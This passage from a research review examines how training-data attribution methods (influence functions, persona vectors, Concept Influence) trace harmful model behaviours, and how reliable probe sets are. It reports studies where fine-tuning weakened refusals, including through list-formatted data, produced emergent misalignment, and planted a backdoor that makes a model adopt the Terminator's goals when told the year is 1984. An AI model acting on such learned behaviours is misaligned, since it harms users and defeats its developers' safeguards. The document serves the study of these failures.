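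They then removed the ten highest-ranked documents (in the new test, ten for each entity), retrained the model, and counted how often it still gave the traced answers. Before the removal, it had given them every time. A lower figure means the removed documents mattered more.

| Method (Llama-3.1-8B) | FTRACE: sources found | FTRACE: answers that remained | New test: sources found | New test: answers that remained |
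|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 87% | 39% | 31% | 27% |
| Representation similarity | 37% | 40% | 63% | 20% |
| LESS | 4% | 29% | 49% | 23% |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 26% | not tested | 63% | 1% |

On FTRACE, LESS found almost none of the official sources, yet removing the documents it chose changed the answers more than removing those BM25 chose. In the new test, gradient similarity and representation similarity found equally many sources, but removing the documents each chose had very different effects on the model. The comparison has no control that removes ten random documents, so only the differences between methods are informative. Those differences suggest that even a carefully built list of "true sources" is a poor substitute for retraining.

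Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, took the opposite approach by adding look-alikes. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, trained nine models on them, and asked questions about the articles. For each article they also wrote a document with the same topic, name, style and much of the same wording, but deleted or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. These documents should rank highly only under a method that goes by resemblance rather than support for the answer.

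The best of eleven text-search methods placed a supporting document in the top ten for 55.7% of the plain questions but only 12.0% of the indirect ones, even though the supporting documents were the same. A scoring model trained to tell sources from look-alikes and other wrong documents reached 77.2% on the plain questions and 17.7% on the indirect ones. So training on contrasts helps, but both approaches still depend heavily on the question's wording.

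The benchmark measures whether a document supports an answer, and its creators warn against reading a high rank as proof that the document caused the answer. The models were also trained on the altered versions, so a look-alike could have influenced an answer, for instance by making an invented name more familiar, and would still count as a wrong result.

### Relevant documents that change little

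Li, Le and colleagues (2026) directly compare relevance with effect in *LoRIF*, which introduces a compressed form of influence functions for large models. They put 1,000 questions to OLMo-3-7B and traced its answers across 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. A judge model rated the top-ranked example for each answer from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). To measure effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on the eight top-ranked examples and recorded how much more probable the original answer became, which is called the tail-patch score.

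| Method | Relevance (1–5) | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA, an earlier gradient method | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 |

Representation similarity found more relevant examples than LoGRA, but training on them had about a quarter of the effect, as measured by the tail-patch score. This score favours gradient methods because it measures the effect of one more training step, which is close to what a gradient predicts. Even so, the low score shows that a document can be on the right topic and still have little effect on the model's answer.

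A training example can also rank highly for questions it doesn't resemble. In one that Li, Le and colleagues describe, the assistant considers whether a request is harmful, adds a disclaimer and then complies. Both gradient methods ranked this example first for many sensitive questions that were unlike it, including one about a legal negligence case. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. That is plausible, but an example with an unusually large gradient could also rank first for many unrelated questions, and they did not retrain the model without this one.

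### Lists and mathematics problems

The idea that harmless data with certain surface features can make a model less safe goes back to He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. Their probe examples were ten harmful requests about illegal activities, paired with answers that complied. They removed harmful content from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and then selected the 100 examples most similar to the probes. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied fully with 13.0% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on 100 random examples, compared with 71.0% after fine-tuning on examples selected by representation similarity and 66.5% on examples selected using gradients.

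The top examples chosen by representation similarity were all lists or bullet points. Of the 100 examples selected with gradients, 45 were requests for a list. Changing the subject of the probe examples changed the format of the selected data. With ten probe examples of hate speech, 32 of the 100 selected examples were mathematics or unit-conversion questions.

He and colleagues had to correct the gradient ranking for two other surface features. They normalised the gradients, because the unscaled ones favoured short texts, and subtracted a matched contrast, the same ten requests with safe answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that the model complied with after training on the 100 highest-ranked or the 100 lowest-ranked examples.

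| Probe set | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 46.6 | 53.1 | 4.9 | 47.9 |
| Harmful minus safe answers | 66.5 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 17.5 |

Without the contrast, the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than the highest-ranked ones. On Dolly, another instruction dataset, the ranking was almost reversed. Subtracting the safe answers corrected the direction of the ranking.

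### Is the shared format a confound or a cause?

He et al. found evidence that the list format itself weakens a model's refusals, so the lists probably didn't come out on top just because the probe answers looked like lists. They rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, in some cases just by putting "1." at the beginning. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The instructions had not changed, so the format must have caused the increase. They suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, and that training on lists makes the model more likely to start with a first step than with an apology.

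In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reduced 1,000 harmless instructions to their core requests, then made versions that asked for a list or a poem. They fine-tuned the model on one version and tested it on 2,134 harmful requests in each style. Compliance rose sharply when the training and test styles matched. The rise was smaller when they also included training data without that style.

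A format can be a real cause of a narrower behaviour than the developer has in mind. If list-style training data mainly makes a model comply with harmful list-style requests, an attribution from list-style probe examples correctly traces that weakness to the data. The attribution becomes misleading when the developer takes that data to be the origin of harmful compliance in general.

Showing that a format causes the behaviour also doesn't show that it ranked highly for that reason. Lists could be harmful and still have ranked highly because they resembled the probe answers. The mathematics questions are better evidence that the ranking reflected a real effect, since they presumably looked nothing like hate speech. Training on 100 random mathematics examples raised compliance to 56.3%.

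Three kinds of evidence would help a developer tell the difference:

- **Rewriting the training documents.** If the behaviour weakens after the developer removes the format, keeps the content and retrains, the format is a cause. The test prompts should include some without the format, to show how far the effect extends.
- **Rewriting the probe examples.** If list-style documents lose their high rank when the same harmful answers appear as prose, the ranking depended on the format of the probes. This could still reflect a real effect that is limited to list-style requests, so the retraining results are needed to interpret it.
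- **Comparing documents with the same format.** He and colleagues found that 100 random lists raised compliance to 39.4%, less than the lists their method selected. The ranking had therefore picked up something harmful beyond the format.

The refusals in DATE-LM are easier to judge, because training on refusals normally makes a model refuse more. An attribution that ranks them among the main causes of harmful answers is probably wrong about the direction of their effect. Retraining without the refusals would settle the question. If the model then complies with more harmful requests, the refusals were reducing its harmful answers.

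## Does a concept direction remove the dependence on examples?

The length, format and topic of a probe answer can all affect the ranking. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues try to avoid this by replacing the loss on a harmful answer with the activation of a direction inside the model that represents a trait such as "evil". A direction has no wording or format of its own, so the ranking should depend less on how any one answer is written.

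### How to compute a persona vector

The directions that Kowal and colleagues use are persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor and control a model's traits. The recipe starts from a short description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) both follow it, with small changes:

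1. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair tells the model under study to be evil, and the other tells it to be harmless.
2. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine 20 questions with five instructions, which gives 100 answers for the trait.
3. A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard those that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait.
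4. The researchers average the activations in one layer over the words of the remaining answers, separately for each side, and subtract:

v = (mean activation for evil answers) − (mean activation for harmless answers)

Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes. If the answers become more evil, v is related to the trait. The subtraction works like He and colleagues' harmful-minus-safe contrast, but uses activations instead of gradients.

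### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Let a(x) be the model's activations on a test text x. The readout is then

φ(θ) = v · a(x)

and the rest of the influence function stays as it was. A document scores high if training on it would make the model's activations on x point more strongly along v. Parameters in later layers can't change a(x), so their part of ∇φ is zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, Kowal and colleagues use a vector at layer 20. Since their approximation of H treats each layer separately, anything the model learns in the last eight layers doesn't count.

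This calculation is as slow as computing an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues simplify it in four steps and arrive at two methods that other researchers had already used.

**Drop H.** Replacing H⁻¹ in the influence function with the identity matrix leaves a plain comparison of gradients. By the chain rule, it equals

−vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g

where g is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of how fast each activation on x changes with each parameter, and J(z) is the same table for z.

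The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how a change learned from z carries over to x. Dropping the Jacobians means replacing this product with the identity matrix, which assumes that pushing one activation up on z pushes the same activation up on x by the same amount and affects no others. The formula then reduces to −v · g, which no longer includes the test text.

**Replace the gradient.** −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues substitute the activations on the training answer minus those on the model's own answer to the same prompt. The result is projection difference:

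v · (a(z) − a(z′))

Here z′ is the training prompt with the model's own answer. This step is the least rigorous of the four, because nothing guarantees that the two answers differ along the gradient.

**Dropping the model's own answer** leaves the vector filter, v · a(z), which measures how strongly a document activates the direction. It is the fastest method because the model only has to read each document, but it ignores what the model would have written anyway. Suppose the training answer scores 5 along v and the model's own answer scores 4.5 for document A, while those scores are 3 and 0 for document B. The vector filter ranks A first, 5 to 3, but projection difference ranks B first, 3 to 0.5, because A would teach the model little new.

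Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 documents:

| Method | Seconds | Uses a test text | Uses the model's own answers to training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | Yes | No |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes | No |
| Projection difference | 142 | No | Yes |
| Vector filter | 57 | No | No |

The vector filter was about 20 times as fast as Concept Influence, and projection difference was about eight times as fast. The true gaps are larger because the time for Concept Influence excludes preparing H.

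### Removing data and retraining

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was good answers. They ranked the documents, removed different shares of them, retrained, and had a judge model score how evil or sycophantic each new model was.

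For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on only the 10–20% of documents that the methods ranked highest often made the model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1% to about 10%. The results for sycophancy were less uniform, and projection difference did best on the opinions and medical advice datasets.

The vector filter was competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful documents among the mathematics problems. One of the wrong solutions is to a problem about a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and it doubles 48 instead of halving it. Nothing in that text is evil, so it is unlikely to activate an "evil" direction, regardless of how training on it changes the model. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend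 the gradient methods when the training data and the test questions are very different.

One query shows how the rankings differ. When asked about getting revenge, a model fine-tuned on the extreme opinions recommended a weapon from the black market and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. Kowal and colleagues sorted the training documents into themes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features that people can often label. Ordinary influence functions gave their highest scores to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while Concept Influence gave its highest scores to slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

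The themes found by Concept Influence look far closer to the behaviour than those found by influence functions, and removing whole themes before retraining also worked better with Concept Influence. Kowal and colleagues report that its top theme scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top theme for influence functions. That ratio means little, because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss.

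The ordinary influence functions used one or five test answers, while Concept Influence used the same answers plus a vector distilled from many more. That vector came from the same research framework as the judge that scored the retrained models. Some of Concept Influence's advantage throughout the comparison may therefore come from having more examples and a definition of "evil" closer to the judge's, rather than from using a direction. A fairer baseline would be an influence function averaged over all the answers behind the vector, with the harmless ones subtracted.

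Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Part of this improvement probably comes from using less data, since evil scores generally rose with the amount of data. The result is still impressive for the method that needs the least compute.

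It may not carry over to traits that are spread more widely through the data. According to *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy was so diffuse in a set of preference data that they couldn't use attribution with a vector to filter it out without removing much of the set.

### Two notions of influence

Kowal and colleagues also compared the rankings directly. Rankings from the three vector-based methods mostly resembled one another more than those from the two low-compute methods resembled rankings from ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence uses both a vector and gradients, and its correlation with influence functions was between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of the four datasets. They conclude that gradient methods measure how training on a document would change the model, while vector methods measure how well the document already matches the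 direction.

In Li and colleagues' terms, Concept Influence changes only the readout, while the vector filter also changes the training process. They show that a similarity score of this kind is the exact effect of one training step, but only in an artificial setting where the activations are frozen and the step ignores what the document teaches the model to predict. These differences are good reason to speak of two notions of influence. The correlations alone can't establish this, because crude approximations to the same quantity could disagree just as much. Schoenegger and Roth found that low agreement between families of methods was stable across models but varied with the task, so the split on these four datasets may not hold elsewhere.

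*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* shows that the difference matters in practice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated features linked to misaligned personas, which is close to a vector filter. The top documents dealt with villains, domination and cruelty. Training on them strengthened the matching feature in 21 of 23 cases but didn't reliably make the models misaligned. In the best attempt with cleaned-up versions of the human texts, 4.6% of answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent.

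When a language model wrote new prompts and answers based on the same documents, up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned, with 5% incoherent. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when the same procedure started from random documents. The content of the retrieved documents therefore had some effect, but so did the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style, which a score based on content alone does not measure.

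The two low-compute methods also run on the model before fine-tuning, so they give a document the same score however the developer then trains the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a case where the score should depend on the training method. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code moved it along a persona direction when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained all of its parameters on the same data.

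### The examples behind the direction

Concept Influence still depends on examples in two places. One is the test text x, which Kowal and colleagues chose from the fine-tuned model's answers that the judge rated highest for the trait. Changing x changes J(x) but not the vector, so another test text can give another ranking. In their experiments, using the top five answers instead of the single top answer made little difference. That is reassuring, though all five came from the same questions and were rated by the same judge.

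The vector itself also depends on the examples. Like the gradient of a probe set, it is an average, so it keeps whatever separates all the evil answers from all the harmless ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, sentence structure, shared words and answer format among the features that often differ between the two sides of a contrast. Projection difference and the vector filter need no test text, but they use the same vector, so any surface confound in it affects the ranking.

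*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested models on deciding whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On contradictory pairs, the models succeeded almost exactly when they answered "contradiction" and failed when they answered "entailment". A vector that contrasts successes with failures therefore captures a preference for one label. Extracting the vector with principal component analysis instead led to the same problem, because the fault was in the contrast set.

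How much a direction changes depends on what the researcher varies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their extraction with a different judge model and got nearly the same vectors, with cosine similarities of at least 0.93. The choice of model that writes the contrasting prompts doesn't seem to matter much either. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors worked for steering whichever of several language models wrote the prompts, though larger models gave slightly better results.

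Changing the kind of text matters much more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three "evil" vectors from OLMo-3-7B, one by describing an evil character, one by continuing a dialogue and one by telling a story. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. All three made the model more evil, by 10 to 13 points on average on a 100-point scale, but they brought out different kinds of evil. The description vector produced more attacks by people whose pride was hurt, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little cruelty for its own sake.

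Braun reports a similar pattern in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). For 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat, seven ways of phrasing the prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Braun also found that steering was less reliable when the activation differences of the individual contrast pairs varied more in direction, a warning sign that developers can easily check for.

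Two vectors that steer a model equally well may still pick out different training data. If activations were normally distributed and spread equally in all directions, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would rank about two thirds of document pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated vectors. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the agreement could be higher or lower.

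A vector can steer something other than the behaviour its name suggests. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions for risk-taking in nine ways, one of which follows the persona-vector recipe. They steered four models with each direction and measured the models' behaviour in two gambling games and their self-reports in two questionnaires. The table counts the combinations of method, model and test in which a direction clearly outperformed random directions.

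| Source of the direction | Effect on choices in the games | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of traits (five methods, including the persona vector) | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game (two methods) | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in a game (two methods) | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |

The directions from trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. Those from instructions seemed to do both, but only 32% of their effect on choices remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues, mainly words about larger quantities. The directions from the models' own choices changed behaviour in the game they came from, but only 7% of the effect carried over to the other game.

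Persona vectors for evil do change what a model writes, but honesty shows a gap similar to the one for risk-taking. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear classifiers trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement worked on the other four but did poorly at detecting lies told to please the user. A developer who ranked training data with such a "truth" direction could easily miss the documents that taught the model to flatter.

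## Do different probe sets for one behaviour lead to the same training data?

Two developers who want to trace the same behaviour will usually write different probe examples, and in principle their rankings of the training data could have nothing in common. The most direct evidence on how much the rankings differ in practice comes from Paulo and colleagues, who varied the questions in their work on emergent misalignment and found that the choice mattered surprisingly little.

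### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues first checked that the full set of 44 questions leads to documents that affect the behaviour. They ranked the 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice by influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained OLMo 3 7B. The readout again used the judge's scores as weights. They repeated each retraining 12 times with different starting values and document orders to even out chance differences.

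| Fifth of the documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All of these documents give bad advice, but the most influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong. In one near the top of the ranking, the assistant tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In one near the bottom, it recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. However, selecting documents by a judge's ratings of such qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. Length and training loss barely predicted influence, so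 the ranking doesn't simply put short or surprising texts first.

Paulo and colleagues also trained a separate model on each tenth of the documents, ranked from least to most influential, and misalignment mostly rose from each tenth to the next. The model trained on the top tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the rate for the bottom tenth was about 20 points lower.

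They also tried an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC did, but removing the documents EK-FAC chose changed the misalignment rate at least as much as removing those WildGuard chose.

### Changing the questions

To test the effect of the probe set, Paulo and colleagues built rankings from 22, 36 or all 44 questions. For each ranking, they again trained models on separate tenths of the documents and tested them on the full set of questions. The relation between rank and misalignment was nearly the same for all three rankings on career, automotive and educational advice.

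This test is weaker than it looks because the 22 questions are half of the 44. If the scores from two halves of a probe set are equally spread out and have a correlation of r, each half has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with the full set. Even if the two halves were uncorrelated (r = 0), each would have a correlation of 0.71 with the full set.

Their other test avoids this overlap. They built a ranking from each of the three groups of questions and checked how well it predicted misalignment on the other two. One group is about the model itself and its views, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another contains requests for help with dangers, such as a pan of burning oil or a child who may have swallowed a battery. Rankings from one group still predicted misalignment on the others, and rankings from the matching group did only slightly better.

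This is the strongest evidence that changing the probe examples doesn't always lead to different training data. The questions in the groups share little vocabulary or subject matter, so the rankings can't depend much on the topics of individual questions.

### What the questions have in common

All 44 questions come from the same line of research on emergent misalignment and measure what may be a single broad change in the model. If bad advice makes a model worse nearly everywhere, any question that detects the change will lead to much the same documents. The question sets may also agree partly because some documents teach bad advice better than others. Training on only the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad answers within the narrow field of training from about 95% to just under 80%. For a behaviour with different causes in different situations, the documents found could depend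 far more on the choice of questions. Deception might be such a behaviour, if one kind of document taught a model to flatter and another taught it to hide its mistakes.

The questions also share a judge, Qwen 3 32B, which produced the scores behind the readout and then graded the retrained models. A mistaken idea of harm could therefore enter both the ranking and its test. Paulo and colleagues found that the judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini. The judge's scores also barely changed when the researchers removed a sentence expressing worry about harm from its instructions. These checks make it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of one judge or one prompt, but two language models can make the same mistake.

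The LessWrong post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a possible mistake of this kind. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several harmless datasets and found emergent misalignment with the usual method, in which a judge scores the model's answers to a set of questions. When they read the answers themselves, they concluded that the method had counted several types of response as misaligned that didn't fit the definition. An attribution based on such scores would partly trace those responses, no matter which of the questions the developer used.

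A developer could repeat the comparison without a judge, because the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes three kinds of test that compare the probabilities a model assigns to given answers. For free-form answers, the paper reports how well each judge agrees with human labels on each behaviour separately, which would show whether a judge is less reliable on some of the behaviours a probe set combines.

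### Other seeds and other models

Agreement between two probe sets needs to be compared with a baseline, such as how much the ranking of training examples changes by chance alone. Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from two training runs of the same model with different random seeds. If two probe sets agree more closely than that on one model, the choice between them affects the ranking less than the random seed does.

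Correlations between different models were much lower. On automotive advice, most were between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice, some were negative. Random variation between runs lowers these figures. The correction used in psychometrics is to divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If every model has a seed-to-seed correlation of 0.8, the range of 0.3 to 0.6 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.75. The models therefore differ in which documents they respond to by more than chance alone would explain.

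Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen and Llama models. These scores still generally separated more harmful from less harmful documents, though less well than OLMo's own scores did. Two rather different lists of documents can therefore have similar effects after retraining.

This matters for the test of the 44 questions, which compared the effects of training on the selected documents rather than comparing the lists themselves. Similar effects are enough for a developer who only wants to make the model safer, but not for one who wants to identify the documents responsible, because two probe sets could select different documents and both pass the test.

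### Reference sets for general ability

Results from data selection are harder to interpret. Jiao and colleagues used attribution to choose web pages for pre-training, with the aim of improving a model's general abilities, and they remark that the right reference set for this is unclear. They tried LAMBADA, which consists of passages from novels in which the model has to predict the last word, and FLAN, a large collection of tasks with instructions. The two sets look very different, but each could stand for "general ability".

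For each reference set, 100,000 of a million web texts were selected, and a one-billion-parameter model was trained on them briefly and scored by its average accuracy on seven benchmarks. With LAMBADA as the reference set and the more mature of two starting models, random selection gave 49.83%, while gradient similarity and a simple keyword search both gave 50.26%. Such small differences can't show whether two selections contain the same texts, because even very different selection methods lead to almost the same accuracy.

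Counting the texts that both selections contain would answer the question directly, but the count would also be affected by the random noise that Jiao and colleagues added to the scores to make the selection more varied. Because of this noise, even two selections made with the same reference set would differ. To measure the effect of the reference set, one should compare the scores without the noise.

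### Questions that change the behaviour being measured

Sometimes a behaviour appears only in response to certain questions. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* uses "weird generalization" to describe a model learning a new behaviour from very narrow training and extending it far beyond that training. One of the paper's models, when told that the year is 1984, adopts the goals of the murderous robot in the first *Terminator* film, the opposite of what it was trained to do. A probe set that never mentions 1984 would miss this behaviour, and averaging prompts set in 1984 with prompts set in other years would mix two opposite behaviours.

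Emergent misalignment may vary more across prompts than a single broad change would. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the distance between a prompt and the training data, measured in the model's activations, strongly predicts how evil the answers are. A developer who chooses prompts close to the training data will therefore measure more misalignment than one who chooses distant prompts. This fits the higher rates of misalignment that Paulo and colleagues found on requests for safety advice, which most resemble the training documents.

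The rate of a behaviour can differ between probe sets without changing how the training documents rank. If every document contributes half as much to the answers on distant prompts, the rate falls but the order stays the same. The transfer between question groups suggests that something like this happens with bad advice, but it may not happen with other behaviours.

### Split-half correlation and Spearman–Brown

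Psychometrics has simple statistics for reliability. Influence scores average over probe examples in the way that marks average over test items, so the statistics carry over, although this use of them has no published precedent. For the 44 questions, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Compute the influence of every document on every question separately, which gives a table of 5,900 rows and 44 columns.
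2. Divide the questions at random into two sets of 22, and average each document's scores within each set.
3. Compute the correlation between the two averages across the 5,900 documents.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many random divisions. This is cheap, since it needs no further gradients.

The average of these correlations is the split-half correlation. All ten answers to a question have to go in the same half. If five went in each half, both halves would contain all 44 questions, and the correlation would only show how much the ranking depends on the sampling of answers.

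Each half is shorter than the full probe set and therefore less reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If two sets of equal size have a correlation of r, the reliability of a set n times as large is

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.5 and n = 2, the full set of 44 questions has a reliability of 1/1.5, or 0.67. Reaching 0.9 takes nine halves, or 198 questions.

The formula comes from splitting each probe gradient into a part that all examples share and an individual part, with the individual parts largely cancelling in the average. It assumes that the questions are of the same kind and that their individual parts are similar in size. A single question with a huge gradient breaks this assumption and dominates whichever half contains it, so the correlation may change a lot depending on how the questions are divided. In that case, the developer should rescale the gradients before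 adding more questions.

### Overlap at the top of the list

A correlation over all documents can hide disagreement about the few that the developer plans to remove. Top-k overlap is the share of documents that two lists of length k have in common. For the top fifth, chance alone gives an overlap of 20%.

Suppose the scores from two probe sets are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8, similar to the agreement between seeds. The two ranked lists then share about 65% of their top fifth but only about 38% of their top hundredth, or 22 of the top 59 documents out of 5,900. Such a pair can agree well enough to filter out a fifth of the data but be too unstable to identify individual documents. Rank-biased overlap averages the overlap at all depths of the list, with the most weight on the top, so it doesn't require a single cutoff k.

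Schoenegger and Roth use rank-biased overlap and two rank correlations to compare attribution methods on the same queries, so their results don't measure sensitivity to the probe set. But different kinds of method agree so little that a developer who changed both the probe examples and the method couldn't tell which change had altered the list of training examples.

Their work also shows a risk in averaging correlations over queries. For each query, they trained a small predictor to tell which of two documents one method ranks higher from the difference between the scores the other method gives them. With gradient similarity scores, the predictor could recover the order given by a method that also uses H, although the average rank correlation between the two methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth interpret such results as agreement on the relative importance of documents.

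But the predictor has a single weight, so it can do little more than copy or reverse the first method's order. An accuracy of 75% on random pairs corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore probably means that the methods agree on some queries and rank documents in opposite order on others. Anyone comparing probe sets should also look at the individual correlations before averaging them.

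### Probe examples as a random sample

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a common practice in research on language. Experimenters would compare, say, how quickly people read nouns and verbs, using a short list of each. Their statistical tests accounted for variation between people but not between words, so they had no grounds for extending the results from the listed words to nouns and verbs in general. Clark argued that they should treat the words, like the people, as a random sample.

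In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) makes the same objection to studies that build a direction inside a model from a single wording of a prompt. The objection applies equally to a behaviour attribution. The average over the 44 questions is the right quantity if a developer cares only about those questions. But if they stand for harmful behaviour in general, other questions could have been used instead, so the ranking has a sampling error.

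Suppose document A's influence averages 0.2 higher than document B's over 16 probe examples, and the difference varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√16, or 0.2, which is as large as the difference itself, so another 16 examples could easily rank B above A.

For a whole ranking, the developer can use the bootstrap, which means drawing 44 questions at random from the original 44, with repeats allowed, ranking the documents again, and repeating the process a thousand times. A document that is in the top 1% in 950 of those rankings is a much more reliable find than one that is in the top 1% in 400.

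### Two halves with the same confound

A serious limitation of all these statistics is that they can't separate the behaviour from other features that every probe shares. If every probe answer is a hostile numbered list, harmless lists can rank highly in both halves of the set, and the split-half correlation will be high. Adding more such answers raises it further. The refusals that misled the attribution methods in DATE-LM could likewise have ranked highly in both halves of the probe set.

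Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates these sources of agreement. It treats each choice in the design of a measurement as a facet and estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from each. For an attribution, the objects of measurement are the training documents, and two possible facets are the format of the probe answers and the individual probe example. With F formats and m probe examples in each, the reliability across new formats and new examples is

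D / (D + A/F + B/(F·m))

- D is the variance between documents that holds across formats, meaning that some documents have more influence than others in every format.
- A is the variance from documents that do better in some formats than in others.
- B is the variance from documents that do better on some probe examples than on others of the same format.

Suppose that D is 1, A is 1 and B is 4. The table compares two kinds of reliability for four probe sets.

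| Probe set | New examples, same formats | New examples, new formats |
|---|---|---|
| 40 examples in one format | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 400 examples in one format | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 examples in each of 4 formats | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 1 example in each of 40 formats | 0.91 | 0.89 |

A developer with 40 examples in one format would get a reliability of 0.95 from the split-half correlation and the Spearman–Brown formula, even though half of what the examples share comes from the format. The developer might therefore mistake the probe set for an excellent one. Using ten times as many examples in the same format would hardly help, but spreading the original 40 over several formats would help a great deal.

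Noël found a real case that resembles the first two rows. Noël wanted to measure whether language models notice they are being tested, using the difference in activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind and paired them in all 36 ways, with identical task texts. Two directions from the same wordings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for two directions from different wordings.

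The choice of wording also changed the conclusions. With one pair of wordings, measured awareness rose with model size (a correlation of 0.94), and with another it fell (−0.82). Comparisons of four models using a single pair of wordings had a reliability of 0.018. Adding tasks could have raised this to at most 0.021, whereas adding wordings could have raised it to 0.541.

The tasks mattered so little partly because Noël used the same text on both sides of the contrast. In another team's data, the form of the items varied, and the direction from a single item had a cosine similarity of only 0.138 with the full direction, so using more items helped. Which facet needs more variety depends on how the developer built the set.

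It is also easy to overcount independent probe choices. The 36 combinations reuse the same 12 wordings. Treating them as 36 independent choices gave a reliability of 0.629, compared with 0.257 when Noël accounted for the reuse. Similarly, 44 questions with ten answers each don't give 440 independent probe examples, because each question is reused ten times.

Separate collections of examples can differ just as much as wordings. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tracks how models' behaviour on various tests changes during pre-training. When the same test used SST-2 and IMDB, two standard collections of film reviews for classifying text as positive or negative, the results had a correlation of only 0.43. Results from paraphrased versions of one collection agreed strongly with each other. A developer who paraphrases 20 probe examples to get 200 will therefore probably overestimate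 how similar the ranking would be with examples from another source.

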